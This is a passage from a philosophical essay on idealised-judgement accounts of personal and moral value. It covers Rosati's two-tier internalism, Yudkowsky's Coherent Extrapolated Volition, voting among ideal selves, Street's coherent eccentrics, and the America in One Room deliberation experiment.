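Requiring the judge to be informed also leaves most of the process unspecified. If a person can't tell from some of the facts what to want for its own sake, they probably can't tell from all of them either. Theorists therefore add further conditions, such as calm, empathy or freedom from bias, and Carlsmith asks why the judge should decide when calm rather than when impassioned. Freedom from bias is especially awkward, because identifying a bias requires a reference value, and the process was meant to supply that value.

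Carlsmith credits the philosopher Nick Beckstead with the more promising idea of importing standards of reasoning from subjects that have right answers. Physicists and statisticians can check which ways of weighing evidence lead to the truth, and a theorist could use the best of these to reach judgements about value. Nobody could accuse her of choosing them to get the moral verdicts she likes, because she would have chosen them for their success elsewhere.

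But successful fields use different standards. Suppose Giovanni has a principle that fits forty-nine of his fifty moral judgements. A mathematician who found one counterexample to a conjecture would reject it. A statistician who found one stray point among fifty would probably keep her curve and suspect the point. Giovanni should give up the principle if he adopts the mathematician's standard, and the odd judgement if he adopts the statistician's. To choose between them, he would need to know whether moral judgements are more like proofs or measurements.

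The theorist could try to settle this with a test from statistics, in which rival models are fitted to part of the data and compared on how well they predict the rest. Given a hundred of Giovanni's judgements, she could fit a simple theory and a complicated one to eighty of them, then use each to predict the other twenty. If the simple theory predicts fourteen correctly and the complicated theory seventeen, the complicated one wins. The test gives a definite result, but it measures how well each theory predicts Giovanni's present judgements. If those judgements are the standard of success, the theorist cannot use the winning theory to show that most of them are mistaken.

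She might say instead that Giovanni already trusts scientific standards and would like to use them in ethics. That may well be true, but then the standards have authority over him because he trusts them.

### Letting the woman choose

Someone who bases value on attitudes will find it natural to let the woman choose the process. Suppose she thinks she would be best able to judge the job after a trial month abroad, two weeks at home and a long talk with her sister. If that process leads her to 60, she can hardly ask why she should care about the result, since she chose the process herself.

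Williams thought everyone's attitudes already favour part of the process. In a 1995 essay, "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame", he held that every rational deliberator has "a general interest in being factually informed" among his motivations. If so, a theorist who corrects the drinker's belief about the petrol is only doing what the drinker already wants. Sobel criticised this justification in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, and there are several grounds for doubting it.

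A man whose mother had Huntington's disease has an even chance of having inherited it, and he may prefer not to find out. Williams could say that the man has a general interest in information but a stronger wish not to know this particular fact. But then the interest is one motivation among many, and Williams would have to explain why it should always override the others when we idealise the man. He could also say that someone who avoids the test isn't a rational deliberator, but then the choice of process would rest on a norm of rationality rather than on the man's own interest.

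People mostly want facts because facts help them get what they want. That explains why the drinker would want the facts, but it is much less clear that it explains why anyone would want information that would change what they want for its own sake. A person can also be curious about something without giving authority to the person she would become by learning it. An altruist may be curious about a novel that turns its readers into egoists, and may gladly read a summary, without thinking that her desires after reading the whole book should decide what is good for her.

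If the woman's interest in information doesn't settle which process is right, her other attitudes have to, and they may conflict. She may trust herself most after a quiet weekend alone and also think that she makes her worst decisions when nobody argues with her. Carlsmith compares her to a group that cannot agree on a voting procedure. The group can't settle the matter by voting with the best procedure, because its members disagree about which one is best. Her choice of process might also depend on the weather, her breakfast or the books she has read lately. If the theorist asks which of her moods best represents her, that answer could depend on her mood too.

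Even if a person's attitudes to procedures were clear, the theorist would need a reason to let them take priority over her other attitudes. Carlsmith's example is Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. Most people would say an ideal Harriet loses the sadistic desire. But her wish to be rid of it is also just a desire, and it is not obvious why being about another desire should give it priority. Sobel mentions a similar complaint by Michael Smith, that a Humean has no reason to prefer a second-order desire to whichever desire is stronger. If Harriet's sadistic desire is intense and her wish to be rid of it is faint, then going by strength would favour the sadistic desire. We may be glad when the second-order desire takes priority, but perhaps only because we already think cruelty is bad.

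The most serious problem with this approach is that the woman cannot be wrong about which process is right, because the right process is whichever one she favours. Suppose today she favours thinking the job over for a weekend, which would leave her rating of it at 80, and next week she favours a trial month, which would bring the rating down to 60. Her 80 is then correct today and 20 points too high next week, although she has learned nothing more about the job. A theorist who wants to say that the weekend was too short needs a standard other than the woman's present preference.

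People do criticise their own procedures. If the woman's chosen process led her to care nothing for her sister, she would probably take that as a sign that something was wrong with the process. Carlsmith suggests that her trust in a process and her attachment to particular things could correct each other, in a higher-level reflective equilibrium. This describes realistically what people do, but someone would still have to say how much trust in a process is enough to outweigh her attachment to her sister. Giovanni had the same difficulty in weighing his principle against his suit.

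### Asking the idealised judge

The theorist cannot correct for possible mistakes in the woman's present view of procedures by asking which process her idealised self would favour. We cannot identify her idealised self until we know how to idealise her, so the definition would be circular.

The circle isn't vicious in every form. A theorist could ask for a process that ratifies itself, in the sense that the judge it produces would choose that same process. Let f(I) be the process that I(P) would choose. Then I is *self-ratifying* if

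f(I) = I.

This condition is clear, and we can test a process against it without already knowing which process is right. But it may not pick out a single process. The equation x² = 4 doesn't define a unique number, because 2 and −2 both satisfy it, and the condition on I may have far more solutions.

A process can lead people to endorse it as the right way to determine what is valuable, even if it makes them care only about paperclips. A technician might rewire a woman's brain so that she wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible, and believes the rewiring let her see clearly for the first time. If he then asked her which process should determine what is valuable, she would choose the rewiring. She would think it reveals what matters. She would also know that it leads people to value paperclips, which long reflection usually doesn't, so more people would make them. The technician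 could do the same with postage stamps, and she would then choose the stamp process just as firmly.

These judges may be thinking clearly. The woman who loves paperclips may know exactly what the technician did to her and be grateful for it. But if her approval shows that paperclips are the right thing for her to value, then the approval of the woman who loves stamps shows the same for stamps, which is why Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is "too cheap".

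The test may also fail a process that most people would respect. Suppose the woman spends a year reading, travelling and listening to people who disagree with her, and becomes wiser and more modest. She now thinks two years would have been better, so her process does not ratify itself. This is the regress of checks in a different form. Her doubts make her fail a test that the woman who loves paperclips passes, because the technician left that woman with no doubts.

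Carlsmith himself gives up the search for a process that has authority before anyone chooses it. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every process he trusted led to it. What he would become is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. This is an attractive reply to the friend, but it makes error much harder to define. If the woman's idealised self has authority only once she grants it, then her 80 is not mistaken merely because that self would say 60.

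### Rosati's two tiers

The paperclip process could not pass a test that also required the woman's approval beforehand. Connie Rosati's "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996) contains the most careful version of this idea, which she calls *two-tier internalism*. Internalism about a person's good, as Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, explains it, is the claim that nothing can be good for somebody unless it has some necessary connection with her capacity to respond to it positively. Rosati makes the connection in two stages. Something can be good for a person only if there are conditions C such that:

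1. Under C, if she considered her actual self's circumstances as someone about to take that self's place, she would want the thing for her actual self.
2. Under *ordinary optimal conditions*, she would care about what she would want for herself under C.

Ordinary optimal conditions are the ones in which most of us make judgements most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of an intense emotion. The conditions C can be much more demanding and might include a lot of information and experience.

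The clause about taking the actual self's place gives some protection against alien judges. Galaxy Joe may recommend a universe of tiny mirrors when he thinks of himself as a spectator, but he might hesitate if he were about to become an ordinary man who has to live in it.

In the second tier, a person's concerns determine which idealisations count, but the results need not all appeal to her. Suppose the woman is sober, rested and reasonably calm, and cares a lot about what she would want after a month abroad but not at all about what she would want after hypnosis or the technician's rewiring. Of these, only the month abroad counts. If it would lead her to want something that does not appeal to her today, that thing can still be good for her, because she already cares about what she would want after the month abroad.

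Enoch's challenge also applies to the second tier. If the woman cares what she would want under C only because she thinks she would track value better there, then on the fixing reading her concern rests on a mistake. The ordinary optimal conditions are also a small idealisation that needs justifying. It seems reasonable to ignore what a drunk woman thinks of procedures, but on the fixing reading the reason cannot be that sober people are better at finding independent facts about value.

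A defender of Rosati can answer the first doubt by saying that the woman may have other reasons to care. She may want to choose between the jobs as they are, or to avoid a decision she will soon regret. Neither reason requires independent facts about value. We could test this by explaining the fixing reading to her. If she still cares, her trust didn't depend on a false belief about tracking. Many people would probably still care, though nobody seems to have run the test.

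The second doubt is harder to answer. For drunkenness and delusion, the defender can say that people rely on being sober and sane whenever they judge anything, including whether a condition is justified. Depression is a more difficult case, as an example from Hawkins shows. Martha, an artist, has regular bouts of severe depression and rightly suspects that they contribute to the quality of her art. Medication would end the bouts and let her have good relationships and succeed at other things, but her art would be much worse. Hawkins supposes that the medicated life would be the best one open to her and argues that a full description of it might not move Martha at all, even when she is well.

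Suppose Martha also thinks that she sees certain things truly only when she is depressed, and wants her depressed self to have a say in the decision. Rosati's conditions count her judgement only when she is well, which is probably wise. But they exclude depression in advance, so if Martha's depressed self would give authority to a different procedure, Rosati's second tier doesn't explain why her healthy self should decide.

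Hawkins borrows another case from Guy Fletcher. Maud is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil and avoids them as far as she can. Suppose that after much study and experience she would lose this belief and want her present self to enjoy life more. If we ask Maud now whether she cares what she would want after abandoning her faith, she may say that she would be damned by then and that nobody should listen to her. In that case, the second tier implies that what that self would want cannot make a life with more pleasure good for her. But if we ask whether she cares what she would want if she knew the truth, she may well say yes, because she thinks her beliefs are true. Both questions could describe the same conditions C, so the second tier needs a rule for describing the conditions to the person whose concern is supposed to select them.

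It is also only a necessary condition, and several sets of conditions may meet it. The woman might care equally about what she would want after a month in the new city and after a month with her ageing parents, but rate the job at 75 after the first and 55 after the second. Hawkins presents C as conditions under which judgement cannot go wrong. On the tracking reading, this requirement would be demanding and might leave only one candidate. On the fixing reading, a person cannot be wrong about her good under whatever conditions define it, so the requirement does not help to choose between the two months.

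### Extrapolated as we wish

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a proposal about what an extremely powerful AI system should try to do. He starts with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his decision, but handing him box B would follow what Yudkowsky calls his *volition*. The case is much like Williams's gin and petrol, but Yudkowsky extends the idea to what all of humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He adds that the system should take these wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted".

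Yudkowsky expected that the extrapolation would not always give a clear answer, and he introduced three terms to describe this. *Spread* is high when the extrapolation could go many different ways. It would be low if four plausible extrapolations of the woman rated the job at 58, 61, 59 and 60, and high if they rated it at 20, 85, 45 and 90. *Muddle* is high when a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. For humankind as a whole, he wanted the system to act only where many people's wishes cohere, and to be readier to hold back than to act.

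Compared with the seven choices that any idealised-judgement account has to make, the proposal covers a good deal of ground, but it returns part of nearly every choice to the people it extrapolates:

| Choice | What Yudkowsky specifies | What he hands back |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Humankind, having grown up further together | How people would influence one another |
| Response | What people would wish | How to interpret those wishes |
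| Information | People know more | How much more, and in what form |
| Consistency | Muddle lowers a wish's influence | Which of a person's conflicting wishes gives way |
| Order | Spread reveals that the result varies | Which order to use |
| End point | People think faster and grow up further | How far is far enough |
| Chooser | People's own wishes about extrapolation | Whether their present or extrapolated wishes count |

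The last row affects all the others. If present wishes determine how to extrapolate people, those wishes cannot be mistaken about the method, and people who wish for different methods need some way to settle their disagreement. If extrapolated wishes determine it, the definition is circular and the paperclip process is a candidate again. Yudkowsky avoids making a permanent choice by treating his proposal as an *initial dynamic*, a first process whose output may include instructions to replace it. The people it extrapolates may prefer a second version, and later a third. This gives the process a definite starting point, but the programmers choose it, and a different first version might lead to a different series of replacements.

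Yudkowsky was trying to design something that would not go badly wrong, rather than to explain what makes a judgement about value true. Someone with that aim can accept a merely decent first version and can reasonably treat a large spread as a reason for caution. But the amount of spread depends on which extrapolations she includes. If she includes only those in which the woman visits her parents first, the ratings may lie close together. If she also includes those in which the woman goes abroad first, they may scatter. She therefore has to decide which processes are serious candidates before she can measure the spread, and making that decision is one of the things the measure was supposed to help her do.

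### Thermometers that agree with one another

Physicists once had a similar problem with temperature. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each instrument and divided the space between them evenly. Thermometers filled with air, mercury and alcohol agreed at the two marks but disagreed elsewhere, because the three fluids expand differently. Nobody could find out which fluid expanded evenly with temperature without already knowing the temperature, and they needed a thermometer to know that.

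In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer while assuming very little. He reasoned that a body can have only one temperature at a time, so two thermometers of the same kind should agree. He built mercury thermometers with different kinds of glass, and at high temperatures their readings differed by several degrees. When he built air thermometers with air at different densities, they agreed closely. He therefore preferred air thermometers, without showing that air expands evenly or relying on any theory about the nature of heat.

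A theorist could test idealising processes in the same way, by varying details that she thinks should not matter and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose she runs three versions of each of these processes on the woman with the job offer:

| Process | Ratings in three versions | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reading reports about the city | 71, 72, 70 | 2 |
| A trial month abroad | 55, 68, 60 | 13 |
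| A pill that makes her rate every option at 50 | 50, 50, 50 | 0 |

The theorist has learned that the result of the trial month depends on details she has not specified. If she wants a process that gives the same result whoever runs it, she has a reason to specify those details or to use the reports. This advantage doesn't depend on any independent fact about value, and none of Carlsmith's three options offers it. But the pill does best on this test, and consistent results can still be wrong, as they would be with thermometers all stuck at 20 °C.

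Regnault could dismiss a stuck thermometer because it gave the same reading for ice and boiling water, and everyone already knew that boiling water is hotter. The theorist can add similar fixed points, such as a requirement that any acceptable process rate a pleasant afternoon above an afternoon of torture. That rules out the pill, and also the paperclip process if both afternoons produce the same number of paperclips. The requirement is sensible, but it exempts a present judgement about value from correction. Each fixed point she adds can exclude more bad processes, but it also leaves fewer present judgements that the remaining processes can show to be mistaken.

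Stability also favours processes in which the judge learns little. The reports gave a steadier result than the trial month partly because they could not surprise the woman. If she had refused to read anything, her rating would have stayed at 80 in every version. A month abroad gives her more opportunity to change her mind, so small differences can affect the outcome in more ways.

Two stable processes that both respect the fixed points may still disagree about a job, with one returning 60 every time and the other 75. If two kinds of thermometer did this, physicists would conclude that at least one was wrong, because they believe that a body has a single temperature, and they could look for a theory of heat to work out which. On the tracking reading, the theorist can reason similarly about the job. On the fixing reading, she has no reason to assume that the job has a single value until she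 has chosen a process. The two results may then be like hardness numbers on different scales, which can differ without either being wrong.

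## What follows when acceptable idealisations disagree

Even after a theorist excludes the pill and the paperclip process, several idealising processes may still meet all her stated conditions. These are the *admissible idealisations* of her account. If the account requires only that the man considering a move to a village live there in both seasons, there are at least two. His rating ends at 61.6 if he starts with winter and at 78.4 if he starts with summer.

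Both numbers come from idealised versions of the same man, and each is supposed to be the village's value for him. Disagreement between people raises different problems. If his sister's idealised self rated the village at 30 because she hates quiet, nobody would have to choose between their ratings, since the village can be good for him and bad for her. Moral disagreement is harder to accept in this way. If his idealised self approved of cruelty to strangers and hers condemned it, most people would want to say that one of them was wrong.

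### Errors by every standard

The most cautious response is to call the man's present rating, J, mistaken only if it is higher than all the ratings r₁, r₂, …, rₙ that the admissible idealisations lead to, or lower than all of them. Such a mistake is a *determinate error*. If J is higher than all of them, it is too high by at least J − max(r) and at most J − min(r).

| Present rating | Compared with 61.6 | Compared with 78.4 | Determinate error |
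|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.6 too low | 28.4 too low | Too low |
| 70 | 8.4 too high | 8.4 too low | None |
| 90 | 28.4 too high | 11.6 too high | Too high |

A rating of 90 is therefore too high by between 11.6 and 28.4 points. A rating of 70 has no determinate error, but that doesn't make it correct, since the same is true of 62 and 78. Carlsmith thinks an idealiser might reasonably tolerate this vagueness, just as we accept that some men are bald although nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes.

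This response leaves the idealising process unchanged and adds a rule for handling several results, which gives a reference interval instead of a single reference value. That can still be enough to settle a choice. Suppose the winter-first self rates staying in town at 60 and the summer-first self rates it at 75. The town's interval, 60 to 75, overlaps with the village's, but each self rates the village higher. If the man now prefers the town, he is determinately wrong about the order of the two, although neither option has a definite rating.

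The rule's weakness is that admitting another process can only remove determinate errors. If a third process led him to 95, his 90 would no longer be determinately too high. Carlsmith says that none of his "remotely plausible" idealised selves want to eat bricks or torture cats, so he would be mistaken to spend his resources on either. But he also thinks a suitable rewiring could turn anyone into a brick-eater. "Plausible" has to exclude that rewiring, and a theorist who can't explain why it does can't identify any determinate errors.

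### Letting the ideal selves vote

If one odd self can veto a criticism that a thousand others support, a natural alternative is to count how many selves support it. A recent discussion of this idea describes a woman called Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. With full information and consistent desires, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also become a violent eco-terrorist who finds her life meaningful and greatly enjoys the company of the people in it. Someone who believes in independent values could exclude the terrorist because killing people is wrong. A theorist who accepts the fixing reading cannot appeal to that reason, and Greenie's other desires may not exclude the terrorist either.

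Suppose that nine ideal selves rank three of the careers as follows:

| Selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Banker | Marine biologist | Conservationist |
| 3 | Conservationist | Marine biologist | Banker |
| 2 | Marine biologist | Conservationist | Banker |

If the career with the most first choices wins, Greenie should become a banker. Yet five of the nine selves prefer both of the other careers to banking. A Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, makes her a marine biologist, with 11 points against 8 for each of the others. A simple majority rule can also fail to give any ranking. If one self prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A and another C to A to B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The selves' collective preferences are then circular, like Francene's, even though each self is consistent.

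The theorist also needs a way to count the selves. Perhaps the four who favour banking differ only in the month when they first read about finance. If she counts them as one, the conservationist has the most first choices. The same difficulty affects the man in the village, because nobody has a neutral way to count the versions of each idealising process. The average of his two idealised ratings is 70, so his present rating of 70 is exactly right. If the theorist distinguishes three versions of the winter-first process and only one of the summer-first process, with the same ratings as before, the average falls to 65.8 and he overrates the village by 4.2 points. If she divides the summer-first process instead, the average rises to 74.2 and he underrates the village by the same amount.

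Voting yields a reference value once the theorist has chosen a rule and a way to count. The philosopher who imagined Greenie expects that experts on voting could find a workable rule, but objects that Greenie might have no motive to follow the result. The selves who vote for the winning career may want it for incompatible reasons, and she could learn all this and remain unmoved without being irrational. A second objection is that Greenie could never work out how the vote would go. This seems weaker to me, because she could not work out what a single fully informed self would want either.

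### Choosing an ideal self

There are two problems with breaking the tie in favour of the ideal self who is most like Greenie as she is now. The first is that likeness is hard to measure. One ideal self might keep all her present desires except her love for her home town, while another keeps that love but drops three minor hobbies. If we count desires, the first is more like her, but if we weigh them by strength, the second might be. The second problem is that it is odd to idealise Greenie because her present attitudes are faulty and then prefer the self who departs from them least.

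Greenie's inventor proposes the *trusteeship solution*, on which a person should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to be if she knew about all of them. Greenie imagines every ideal version of herself, each with a settled plan for her life, and puts one in charge. That self acts as a trustee, using her own judgement on Greenie's behalf, and need not follow Greenie's present wishes. People do something similar when they pick a role model, or turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who would succeed in it.

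The theorist idealised Greenie because she didn't trust Greenie's judgement, but she can still defend giving Greenie the final say, because idealisation has already removed the plans that rest on ignorance or confusion. Greenie chooses only among selves who are equally well informed and coherent, so no standard remains for her choice to violate. This is better than letting her choose any process she likes, because the limits on her choice preserve every determinate error. Whichever self the man in the village puts in charge, his 90 is too high. His 70 is 8.4 points too high if he chooses the winter-first self and 8.4 points too low if he chooses the other.

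Another objection is that a person who can choose any ideal self can never go wrong by switching. Suppose Greenie puts the conservationist in charge and a month later starts behaving like the banker. A defender of trusteeship can reply that her ideal selves have changed. Any banker available to her now must be an idealisation of someone who has committed herself to conservation, and must reflect whatever importance she gives to commitments and to the work she has already done. Greenie may follow such a banker if one still exists, but otherwise the switch is a mistake.

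The proposal adds a chooser and a set of candidates to the specification, and it yields a reference value if she would make a definite choice. I doubt we can assume she would. To see every ideal self, Greenie would need far more knowledge and imagination than she has, so the "actual" self who chooses is already an idealised one. She would also have to consider the candidates in some order, which could affect her choice. If she met the eco-terrorist first, she might be thrilled to discover an unknown side of herself, but if she had already spent a week with the marine biologist, she might be appalled by the eco-terrorist. The proposal concedes that if her choice is indeterminate, the original problem remains.

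### Carlsmith's open sea

Carlsmith would let the person reject all of her ideal selves, even if they agreed, as he advised the friend who feared becoming Voldemort. He thinks many idealisers still treat the idealised self much as believers in independent values treat the true values, as something "out there" that every choice should conform to. He borrows Ruth Chang's distinction between passive and active views of ethics to describe what this leaves out. If someone believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it, her theory helps her no more than Dorsey's would help Felicity, so she has to make the choice herself.

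He concludes that idealising theories need to be less like a poor substitute for realism and more like existentialism, because people partly make themselves through their choices. He still finds it useful to imagine idealised advisers, such as a ghost version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as vividly as his own. He trusts this ghost a great deal, because it is patient and he could understand anything it understands. If it copies itself, modifies its own mind and builds a civilisation, he still wishes it well but gradually loses confidence in its values. At some point, he thinks, there is nothing left to discover about whether the ghosts have gone wrong, and he has to decide how far to follow them.

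Some people would say that we should act as if all good ways of reflecting lead to the same place. They reason that if these ways do converge, someone who sticks to her present convictions may miss something important, and if they don't, it hardly matters where she ends up. This wager is sensible for someone with no firm views. But someone devoted to relieving poverty has something to lose if reflection happens to lead her elsewhere, and where she ends up matters to her even if nothing independent makes her devotion correct.

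Carlsmith deliberately leaves the specification unfinished. He can still fault Williams's drinker, but the man in the village has no reference value until he gives some adviser authority, which he can do in degrees or take back. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one. He observes that the person cares a lot about which way she goes, unlike someone picking between two identical tins of soup. That is true, but it doesn't show that her choice isn't arbitrary, because an anxious person can care a lot about an arbitrary choice.

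### Would fully rational people agree?

Most of these responses leave one person able to settle the matter. But when the idealised versions of different people disagree, none of them has special authority over the rest. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tries to avoid this difficulty by arguing that they would agree. As Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values*, Smith hoped to show how moral claims could be both objective and motivating. People expect them to be both, which is puzzling if motivation depends on each person's desires. If every fully rational person would want the same thing done in given circumstances, a moral claim could be about those shared desires and so meet both expectations.

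In the book, Smith claims that statements about normative reasons can be true only if the desires of fully rational agents converge, and that we have grounds for some confidence that they would. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, separates these claims and argues that Smith adequately justifies neither.

The first claim needs a strong defence. Smith can allow for his wine and beer drinkers by treating their tastes as part of their circumstances, so that all fully rational agents would agree on what someone with either taste should do. But a sadist's love of cruelty could then be part of his circumstances too, and fully rational agents might all agree that someone who loves cruelty has a reason to be cruel. To prevent this, Smith has to separate values that all fully rational agents must share from tastes that may vary. The claim also shares a weakness with Firth's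 account, since one fully rational dissenter is enough to make a statement about reasons false.

To support the second claim, Smith points out that people who once disagreed bitterly about slavery now largely agree, partly because of argument. The blog post *Convergence Ethics and A Priori* (2005) also draws a parallel with logic and mathematics. We might explain a priori truths, which we can know without observation, as what everyone would believe if their beliefs about such matters were informed, coherent and unified. Replacing "belief" with "desire" and "a priori true" with "valuable" gives roughly Smith's account of value. The post claims that we have as much reason to expect desires to converge as beliefs, but acknowledges the widespread view that two perfectly informed and rational people could still value different things.

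The parallel helps Smith less than it seems to. Somebody who denies a theorem usually has to accept a contradiction or reject a step that she can check for herself. But a person who wants to count blades of grass all day, and understands what she is giving up, need not accept any contradiction. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book gave the wrong account of how anyone can criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake. He now looks for a better one in the metaphysics of agency, the study of what it is to be an agent.

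### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street's 2009 article "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" takes the opposite side. She discusses *ideally coherent eccentrics*, imaginary people whose values are informed and consistent but very strange. Allan Gibbard's version of the emperor Caligula, for example, wants above all to make other people suffer, and this desire survives full information and conflicts with nothing else he values. Street holds that what matters to a person depends on her own values, so such a Caligula would have reason to be cruel. She thinks this sounds absurd partly because readers mistakenly picture an ordinary cruel man, who probably has some affection or shame that a critic could appeal to, whereas the coherent Caligula has none.

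Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that Street distinguishes two ways of understanding him. On one, his preferences change at midnight, and he spends Tuesday regretting what he arranged on Monday, so his earlier selves are effectively in conflict with his Tuesday selves. Each self could be consistent while it lasts, so a theorist would have to say which one to idealise, and the disagreement within him would look a lot like disagreement between people.

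Eccentrics make the unanimity rule useless when it is applied across different people. If Caligula's idealised self rates an act of cruelty at 100 and everyone else's rates it at 0, every possible rating lies within the range, so nobody's judgement about cruelty is determinately wrong.

A theorist can accommodate disagreement between acceptable idealisations by relativising value to the judge. An act is then right or wrong relative to a person, depending on how that person's idealised self responds to it. The theorist doesn't have to prove that all rational people agree, and no contradiction arises when Caligula's idealised self approves of cruelty that other people's idealised selves condemn. A person's present judgements can still be mistaken relative to herself. For example, if a decent person rates the cruelty at 40 because she doesn't know how much it hurts, and her idealised self would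 rate it at 0, her rating is 40 points too high.

She gives up the claim that Caligula is mistaken by a standard that applies to him. His rating of 100 has an error of 100 when measured against her idealised values and no error when measured against his own. She can still hate what he does and help lock him up. She can even say truly that "Caligula ought not to be cruel", on a theory of meaning where "ought" refers to the speaker's own idealised values, but this changes only which words she may use. Some people find the loss tolerable, since an argument would not have stopped Caligula anyway, while others think it defeats the purpose of having a moral theory.

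### Ten metres and a hundred miles

How much this matters in practice depends on how far ordinary people would diverge. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that present agreement on the value of health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence that they wouldn't diverge much. Health and money are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims will want both. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And hardly anyone has done much moral reflection yet, so views that are close now could still end up far apart. Similarly, two people who walk from the same spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

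The image illustrates why being close together now would prove little, but it doesn't show that people will separate. Walkers all heading for the same hill get closer together as they go. On the tracking reading, an independent truth about value could be such a hill. On the fixing reading, something else has to bring people together, and Forethought's essay argues that nothing obvious will. An objectively correct idealising process might, but someone who doubts that there are objective facts about value has little reason to believe that such a process exists. If people instead reflect in whatever way they prefer, they have to settle many "free parameters", such as how much weight to give simplicity and how far to let reflection take them from their starting views. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, and still disagree about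 what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it.

The essay also weakens Smith's appeal to history. Values may have become more alike because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win wars, because industrial economies reward certain attitudes, or because trade encourages people to fit in. None of these explanations implies that rational people with unlimited time would agree. But Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard for agreement, which is that people would aim at nearly the same ideal future. Determinate errors require much less agreement. For example, two utilitarians who disagree about the best possible experience can agree that an afternoon of torture is bad.

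### A weekend in Dallas

Nobody can observe fully rational people, but political scientists have observed ordinary people deliberating under good conditions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an experiment that brought a stratified random sample of 526 registered voters from across the country to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They read briefing materials that experts with opposing views had checked for balance, talked in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts. Before and after the weekend, they confidentially rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They did not have to reach a group decision. A control group of 844 people answered much the same questions without attending, and their views hardly changed.

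Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. According to Stanford News (2021), they moved closer together on 22 of these, significantly so on 19. The change in the gap between the parties' average ratings varied a lot:

| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees resettle in the US | 3.75 | 2.33 |
| Continue protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.10 | 3.14 |
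| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.07 | 3.26 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.59 | 4.98 |

The increases in the last two rows were not statistically significant. On refugees, both parties moved in the same direction, but the gap shrank because Republicans moved further (from 7.05 to 4.72) than Democrats (from 3.30 to 2.39).

This is strong evidence that people can come closer after discussing their differences in a well-run setting. It is weaker evidence about whether their ultimate values would converge. Someone may change her mind about refugees because she learns what they cost or how dangerous their countries are, without changing her values. A weekend is also short compared with the reflection that idealisation may involve. The change may not last. PolicyEd's summary for students says that participants eventually returned to their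 old views, although Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay by one of the researchers, claims a lasting effect on how thoughtfully they voted.

The results also depended on the procedure. Fishkin and colleagues point out that in earlier experiments of this kind, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. They add that partisans who only read opposing facts may hold their views more firmly, and that discussion among like-minded people can make their views more extreme. A theorist who idealised these voters only by informing them might therefore have found much less agreement than one who also had them discuss the issues with strangers and a moderator.

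### What agreement would show

The village example shows that changing the procedure can affect agreement even if everyone has the same experiences. Suppose the man and his sister both start at 70. Winter pulls them both towards 40, but summer pulls him towards 100 and her only towards 50. As before, the first season closes 60% of the gap and the second closes 20%. With winter first, he ends at 61.6 and she ends at 51.6, a difference of 10 points. With summer first, they end at 78.4 and 54.4, a difference of 24. A theorist who tried only the winter-first process and decided that 10 points was close enough would report an agreement that does not hold when summer comes first.

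Even if people agreed under every admissible procedure, their agreement need not come from an independent fact. People share much of their biology, and a procedure that gives them all the same experiences may make them more alike. On the fixing reading, such agreement would still be welcome, because it would give everyone a common reference value without requiring an independent fact.

On the tracking reading, agreement is evidence of an independent fact only to the extent that it is more likely if there is such a fact than if there isn't. Suppose somebody thinks it 50% likely that there is an independent fact about whether cruelty is bad. She thinks idealised judges would agree with probability 0.8 if there is and 0.7 if there isn't, because people are so alike anyway. If she learns that they agree, she should raise her 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. If Caligula and a few intelligent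 aliens also agreed, shared human biology would explain much less of the agreement, and the evidence would be stronger.
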